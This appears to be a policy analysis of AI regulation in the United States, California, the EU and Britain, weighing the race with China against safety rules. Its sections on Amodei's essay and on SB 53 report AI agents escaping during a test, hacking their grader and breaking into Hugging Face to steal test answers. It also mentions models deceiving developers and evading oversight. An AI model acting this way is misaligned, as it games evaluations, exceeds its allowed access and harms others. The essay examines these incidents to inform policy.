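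The ban's most influential opponents talked about present harms. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, where a state law protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, feared the ban would leave children and artists unprotected. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed, so the margin overstates how many senators opposed the ban or rejected the race argument.

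Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a focus on "deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control." The plan's main title is "Winning the AI Race," but it also addressed speculative risks. The White House accepted that frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It wanted government scientists to work with developers to evaluate models for these dangers, and it recommended research on how to understand and control AI. It also wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

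The plan gave less consideration to people who live near data centres. It recommended faster permits and lighter rules under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. Here the government proposed to study the uncertain dangers while accepting more pollution, a harm doctors already know how to measure, though faster permits at least help in the race.

Federal officials have also acted on present harm where doing so did not slow AI development. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

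In December, Trump returned to state AI laws with a White House order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he wrote that American leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains." A federal law or policy can override, or *preempt*, state laws on the same subject, but a president can't preempt them simply by signing an order. Trump therefore told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold broadband money, and asked for a bill that Congress could pass to preempt those laws.

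His main evidence that state laws were a burden was that companies might face fifty different sets of them. He also singled out Colorado's law on discrimination, which he said might force AI models to give false answers, but that objection has little to do with speed. He treated the burden on developers as concrete and left out the rejected job applicants whom the Colorado law was meant to protect. He did exempt child safety laws from the preemption he wanted from Congress, so he was willing to let states slow companies down a little to protect children but not job applicants.

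### A voluntary review and a ban

Around the start of June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models. Companies could choose whether to submit a model, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The order was consistent with what Hegseth had been telling the military for the previous five months, which was to put speed ahead of concerns about imperfect alignment.

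The same month, the government banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. Officials feared that people could get around the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Garekar reports that officials had to use export control law because the country has no AI safety law.

This is the clearest case of the federal government accepting a slowdown in AI development. Two weeks is about half the delay that Zuckerberg says could add significant risk, and about 5 to 8 percent of a six-to-nine-month lead. The lead probably shrank by less than that, because other American developers could keep working. But Anthropic was a leading developer, and the government stopped it because of attacks that might happen. Hacking is a familiar crime, but nobody could have worked out from past cases how much damage these models would do.

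A race advocate can reasonably argue that the ban may have helped the United States against its rivals, because foreign hackers who got around the safeguards could have used American models to attack American companies. The same argument also supports checking frontier models before their release, which Trump had just left to the companies.

The government therefore must have believed that this danger justified a two-week delay and that others did not. People who talk about winning the race usually avoid such comparisons. Export controls were an awkward way to act on that belief, because Congress wrote them to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. A developer can't learn from them what safeguards a model needs or how long a review will take. A published test with a deadline might have delayed Anthropic less than a ban it couldn't plan for.

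### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These developers would have to cover dangers from models they use only internally, including the danger of a model evading human oversight. Trahan's office said the bill would also set national standards for audits and whistleblower protection.

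The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition makes the speculative danger concrete enough for a court to discuss. It doesn't depend on estimates of the probability of human extinction, so it avoids much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on them.

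A company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it broke the safety rules. That would be most of the daily revenue of a company that only just fell under the rules. But Anthropic pays SpaceX about forty times the maximum penalty each day for computing power, so the largest developers might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to delay an important model.

In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI, so a state could keep protecting job applicants and people misidentified by police software. The preemption is therefore much better targeted than the 2025 ban.

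Trahan's office said the bill would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It would also replace state laws on frontier safety, though state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to loss of control but thought the bill offered too little to justify restricting the states. Their objection is strongest if AI changes greatly within three years, since states couldn't respond to a danger in AI development that Congress had overlooked.

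### Amodei's case for slowing down

In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments move slowly, comparing them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a day to say hello. On September 12, he asked the industry to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents had also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults might take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions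 of dollars in damage.

The break-in happened, and so did similar but less serious incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. The forecast of six to twelve months is Amodei's own judgment, and he doesn't show how he arrived at it. Someone who doubts that timeline could still accept that the break-in revealed a fault that will matter more as models improve.

Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He set out three steps:

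1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. The evaluators check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law can forbid rivals from coordinating.
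3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models can show researchers what goes wrong, so extra time is now worth having. This is a good answer to people who say governments should wait until they know more, because he agrees that waiting was right in 2023 but thinks the evidence is now available.

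Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. But Dan Wang estimates that the lead is less than a year. If American companies alone fell a year behind their present course, China would probably overtake them, unless slower American progress also left Chinese developers with less to copy. His plan therefore requires either an agreement with China or measures that slow China down, and Amodei has called for both.

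He had long taken the race argument seriously. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said of the claim that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, "That argument is absolutely correct." He also thought that being ahead would make it easier to escape the pressure to race. In his September essay, he doesn't abandon that view, but he puts much more weight on what could go wrong in the meantime.

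### Support and suspicion

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Musk and Hassabis also supported a slowdown, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated that he agreed. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to create the means to pace AI development. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played down the danger.

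Trump replied on September 13 that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen." He also said that winning would help address the risks, without explaining how. If Amodei's forecast is roughly right, the danger could arrive within a year, and Trump gave no reason to think the race would be over by then.

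The next day Trump called the warnings a hoax in a phone call that Huang took on stage at a conference. He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president." The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026) reported his claim that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He may have meant the June ban, in which case he was citing a delay to a frontier model as proof that nobody needed to worry about safety.

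Sacks, who by then had left his post as the administration's senior AI official but still helped lead a White House advisory council, accused the companies of self-interest. He suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. He told the leading companies to slow down on their own if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He added that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

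Sacks was right that Anthropic needed no permission to delay its own models, and OpenAI had paused training that summer without being told to. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, which is why Amodei wanted a common limit. Sacks's remark about liability also counts against his own position. If fear of lawsuits makes companies more careful with dangerous models, liability is an effective safeguard, and Congress should hesitate before weakening it.

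Trump and Sacks also gave incompatible accounts of the companies' motives. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." Sacks thought regulation would entrench the companies. A particular rule might do either, but the regulation they call for can hardly do both.

Critics of the industry shared some of the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observed that Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down. That motive fits Altman and Musk less well, since their companies were trying to catch up, although all three men might gain from rules that keep out newcomers. Karpf drew a different conclusion than Sacks did, arguing against letting companies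 regulate themselves.

### Johnson and the White House accord

House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but warned that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. When CNN asked him about regulation, he said, "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He urged Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he said that AI companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

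Johnson combined the race argument with the case for waiting. He said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution," but didn't want lawmakers to rush into rules they didn't understand (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, wanted to slow development but had no detailed plan either. Some Republicans disagreed with their leaders. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development."

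Johnson asked for a meeting of political leaders and AI executives, and Trump held one on September 29. The meeting produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence." Company leaders promised strong internal controls and several layers of internal and external review. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions independent audits, protections against models accessing systems without authorization, and Trump's plan for a ten-person safety oversight board.

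The voluntary accord adopted part of Amodei's first step, outside scrutiny, but set no limit on speed. Trump told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Basu summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

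Two remarks made that day weaken the case for relying on voluntary promises. Trump said the United States was "leading by a lot." If so, it has time for a month of testing. Johnson said that "safety and innovation are not mutually exclusive pursuits," in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (Speaker of the House Mike Johnson, 2026). If he is right, the race is no reason to keep the promises voluntary. Johnson's better argument was that AI changes too fast for Congress, since it had already made much of the advice lawmakers prepared in 2024 obsolete. But Congress could deal with that by setting general duties and letting an agency update the tests.

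### What voters prefer

In polls, Americans have mostly said they would accept slower progress for more safety. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed about 3,000 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that means developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means reducing those rules. Eighty per cent chose maintaining the rules, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible.

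The question doesn't mention China or give the length of the delay. It also combines AI safety with data security, so some people may have been thinking mainly about their personal data. A 2024 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, did mention the race. Respondents chose between moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI and a "careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred caution. The wording probably inflated that result, because few people would choose an option that seemed to help terrorists.

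Together, the polls are good evidence that voters don't put speed above every other goal. They can't show how many people would accept a particular safeguard if they believed it would make the United States lose its lead, and both polls predate the break-ins of 2026.

In November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, so the election wasn't a referendum on the race. But investors seem to have thought the result mattered, since technology shares lost $2.5 trillion over the following days.

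### The bills before Congress

Proposals in late 2026 ranged from a ban to a duty to take care. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill rests on the judgment that loss of control is certain enough to justify giving up a great deal of speed, and it would be hard to defend if China kept developing advanced AI. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

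Senate majority leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a more moderate bill. It would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing about who should test the models.

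Amodei proposed his own principles for legislation in a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) discussed on December 2 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wanted risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. The speed limit conflicts most directly with racing. The other measures need not delay a model much if companies do the work during training.

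Sponsors of any bill that hasn't passed by early January would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Trump could veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. The Senate proposal may have the best chance because two of its three negotiators are Republicans. Its most controversial provision would give officials explicit authority to block a model, as they did to Anthropic in June, and would give the company a way to appeal.

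## How California, the European Union and Britain have weighed the risks

California's legislature passed a bill on testing frontier models in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, signed a weaker law a year later, and by November 2026 was proposing some of the safeguards he had rejected. Congress was still arguing in late 2026 about who should test the models.

### What SB 1047 would have required

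Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a company would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan that included tests, and be able to shut down the model and every copy the company controlled.

Before release, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm." The term mainly covered mass casualties from biological and similar weapons, and damage of at least $500 million from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from serious crimes a model committed with little human supervision. The company could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

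From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each company every year, and companies would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. A violation that did harm or imminently threatened public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeated violation.

Wiener's bill would not have imposed a waiting period or required companies to get an official's permission before releasing a model. The delay would have depended on how long the tests took and how cautiously a company's lawyers interpreted the word "unreasonable."

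### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give people "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model even when people used it for basic tasks.

The first point is good, but it is a reason to cover more models. The second is weaker, because the same general-purpose model that drafts emails can also help plan a cyberattack, even if most customers only want emails.

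Newsom wanted a better study of how AI's abilities were developing before the state imposed such rules, but he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored the bill, called the veto a dangerous gamble and said that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly."

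Opponents of the bill had warned that it would help China, but Newsom did not mention China. He pointed out that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about curtailing innovation, a concern that does not depend on competition with China.

In the month before the veto, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, according to his office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). One made it a crime to distribute realistic fake sexual images that cause the person depicted serious distress. Another stopped health insurers from letting software replace a medical professional's decision about a patient's care. Others protected performers from AI copies of their voices and required political committees to disclose AI-generated material in their ads.

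Newsom said these bills dealt with "specific, known risks." They also took up hardly any of frontier developers' time. Most apply to insurers, online platforms, political campaigns and people who misuse AI, while the developers' main new duties were to describe their training data and make AI-generated content identifiable. So it is hard to tell whether Newsom preferred these bills because the harms were certain or because the technology industry minded them less. He did sign one bill on catastrophic dangers, which required the state's emergency office to study AI threats to infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties.

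### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom also asked three academics to lead a study of frontier models so that the state could learn while it waited. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) completed it the following June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They wrote that evidence should include predictions, simulations and attempts to make models misbehave, as well as harms already observed. By that standard, a government can't reject a rule merely because nobody has been hurt yet.

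Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds based on measures such as computing power imperfect but often necessary, a milder view than Newsom's. They recommended more transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Their report did not cover AI's effects on jobs or the environmental effects of data centres, so it could not help the state weigh those harms against the larger dangers.

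On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. The table compares the two bills, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the penalties in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
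| Safety plan | Must meet a legal duty of reasonable care | Company writes its own plan, publishes it and must follow it |
| Release of dangerous models | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Independent audits | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
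| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Newsom accepted the size threshold he had criticised. Wiener gave up mostly substantive rules, and many of those that remained were process rules of the kind Casper and colleagues recommend. Analysts for the California Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company can comply by publishing an undemanding safety plan and following it.

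The penalties also shrank. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that California could provide a blueprint for others while the country had no national AI safety standards. He again named no foreign rival.

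New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, the deadline Wiener originally wanted.

### An escape that nobody had to report

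SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, about 700 AI agents joined the attack to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The problem was how SB 53 defines an incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 people killed or injured or over $1 billion of damage, the same as in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. A model's deception of its developer counts if it materially increases that risk, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar escapes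 at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

The public learned of the break-in because the companies chose to disclose it. Hugging Face announced it on July 16 and OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports Wiener's view that Newsom made a mistake by choosing the narrower law. Wiener is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers might have disputed "demonstrably," but the definition did not require an injury. But the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models would not have helped, because it did not apply to training or reasonable testing,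 and these models escaped during a test.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed laws creating a framework for independent safety assessors and a register of AI auditors.

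California published its recommendations in November 2026 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set the safety standards itself and require independent testing at every stage from training to use. Officials could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. They could also limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its successor without human help. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to these proposals.

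A limit on self-improvement could slow frontier development far more than a month of testing. Because so many leading American developers are in California, the state could shrink the national lead on its own. A race advocate could fairly ask what California would do if Chinese companies had no such limit.

California's two-year wait has done little damage so far. The break-in was small, and the state can now write rules with a real failure in mind. But California was lucky in how it learned of the failure. Newsom had postponed stronger rules to wait for more evidence, and the reporting law he then signed was too narrow to collect the most important evidence of 2026.

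### Europe's two sets of rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and for powerful models. The rules for high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants, marking exams and checking migrants at borders, mostly concern present harms. Companies that sell software for these uses must manage its risks, check their data for bias, keep records and allow a person to oversee the results.

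The other set covers *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk," which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The voluntary code of practice that Meta refused to sign lists four systemic risks: help with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, which is as speculative as any risk Newsom postponed addressing in 2024.

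In late 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The final version took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the rules for high-risk uses were due to start. Rules on AI in hiring, education, border control and several other areas will now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules on AI in products such as lifts and toys will apply from August 2, 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

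The compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the European Union did not delay the duties for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's AI Office was due to begin enforcing them in August 2026.

### Why Europe delayed the rules on uses

The official reason was that the technical standards and guidelines companies needed to comply weren't ready, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This is a reasonable argument for some duties. If a law requires software used in hiring to be accurate but nobody has settled how to measure accuracy, a careful company may spend a lot of money and still break the law.

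Other duties don't need a technical standard. An employer can tell an applicant that AI helped to assess her before any standard exists. The European Union could have applied those rules on time and delayed the rest.

Competitiveness also played a part. The Omnibus belongs to a wider programme to simplify European regulation, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes its aim as reducing the regulatory burden. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote an influential report in 2024 on how Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until governments better understood their drawbacks.

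So the European Union postponed concrete protections while keeping rules on less certain dangers. An applicant rejected by biased software in early 2027 won't have the protection she would have had under the original timetable, although European privacy and equality laws will still apply. The developer of a powerful enough model already has to consider whether people could lose control of it.

But the Omnibus did not treat every present harm this way. Lawmakers added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Lawmakers also gave companies broader legal permission to use personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

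The European Union delayed its rules on hiring software but kept the duties to test powerful models. A government trying to win a race to the best model would have done almost the reverse. Europe's choice makes more sense as help for the many European firms that sell or use AI products. Few frontier developers are European, so the Union could keep its rules for the most powerful models knowing that American companies would pay most of the cost.

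### Britain's AI institute

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The British government also launched the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. The institute's original remit covered risks from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of people losing control of AI.

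Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would study how AI could be used for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team for criminal misuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

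Kyle said the institute's work would not change. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that bias had never been central to that work and that other parts of his department dealt with discrimination. This is hard to accept in full because the institute's original remit included bias, though it may have done little work on the subject. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned," according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

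The institute kept fraud, which hurts people now, in its remit, so Kyle didn't favour speculative risks over present harms in general. He also told Parliament that dangers might come from the models themselves, and that Britain must not ignore them even though nobody knew their full extent. But he left out bias, a present harm that doesn't threaten security. If biased software turned a woman down for a job, her problem went to other officials, who may not have the institute's access to unreleased models.

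The government also cited economic growth as a reason for the change. On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. The agreement gives ministers a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models their institute tests.

The institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to block a release. Britain can therefore study catastrophic dangers without slowing developers down much, but companies can ignore the institute's findings.

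Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and in June that they had put it off for at least another year to write a broader one that also covered copyright.

If the first report is right, the American race argument delayed a British safeguard, even though Britain was not close to leading the race. Kyle's own language about rivalry was mild. He wanted the "democratic world" to keep its leadership in AI, but he gave this as a reason for governments to understand the technology, and he didn't call for weaker safeguards.

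### The three governments compared

| Government | What it acted on | What it postponed | Reason for postponing | Whether it cited a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Deepfakes, copies of performers, insurers' use of AI | Duties to test frontier models and keep dangerous ones off the market | Model size is a poor guide to risk, and the state needed more evidence | No |
| California, 2025–26 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Mandatory audits and shutdown powers, which the state recommended in November 2026 | A balance between innovation and public safety | Not in the signing message |
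| European Union, 2026 | Systemic risks from general-purpose models, sexual deepfakes | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028 | Missing technical standards and the burden on companies | Not in the official reason, though Draghi compared Europe with the United States and China |
| Britain, 2025 | Tests for weapons, hacking, crime and loss of control | Binding rules for the most powerful models. The institute also dropped bias | Reportedly to stay in line with Washington, then to write a broader bill | No country by name, but Kyle wanted democracies to keep their lead |
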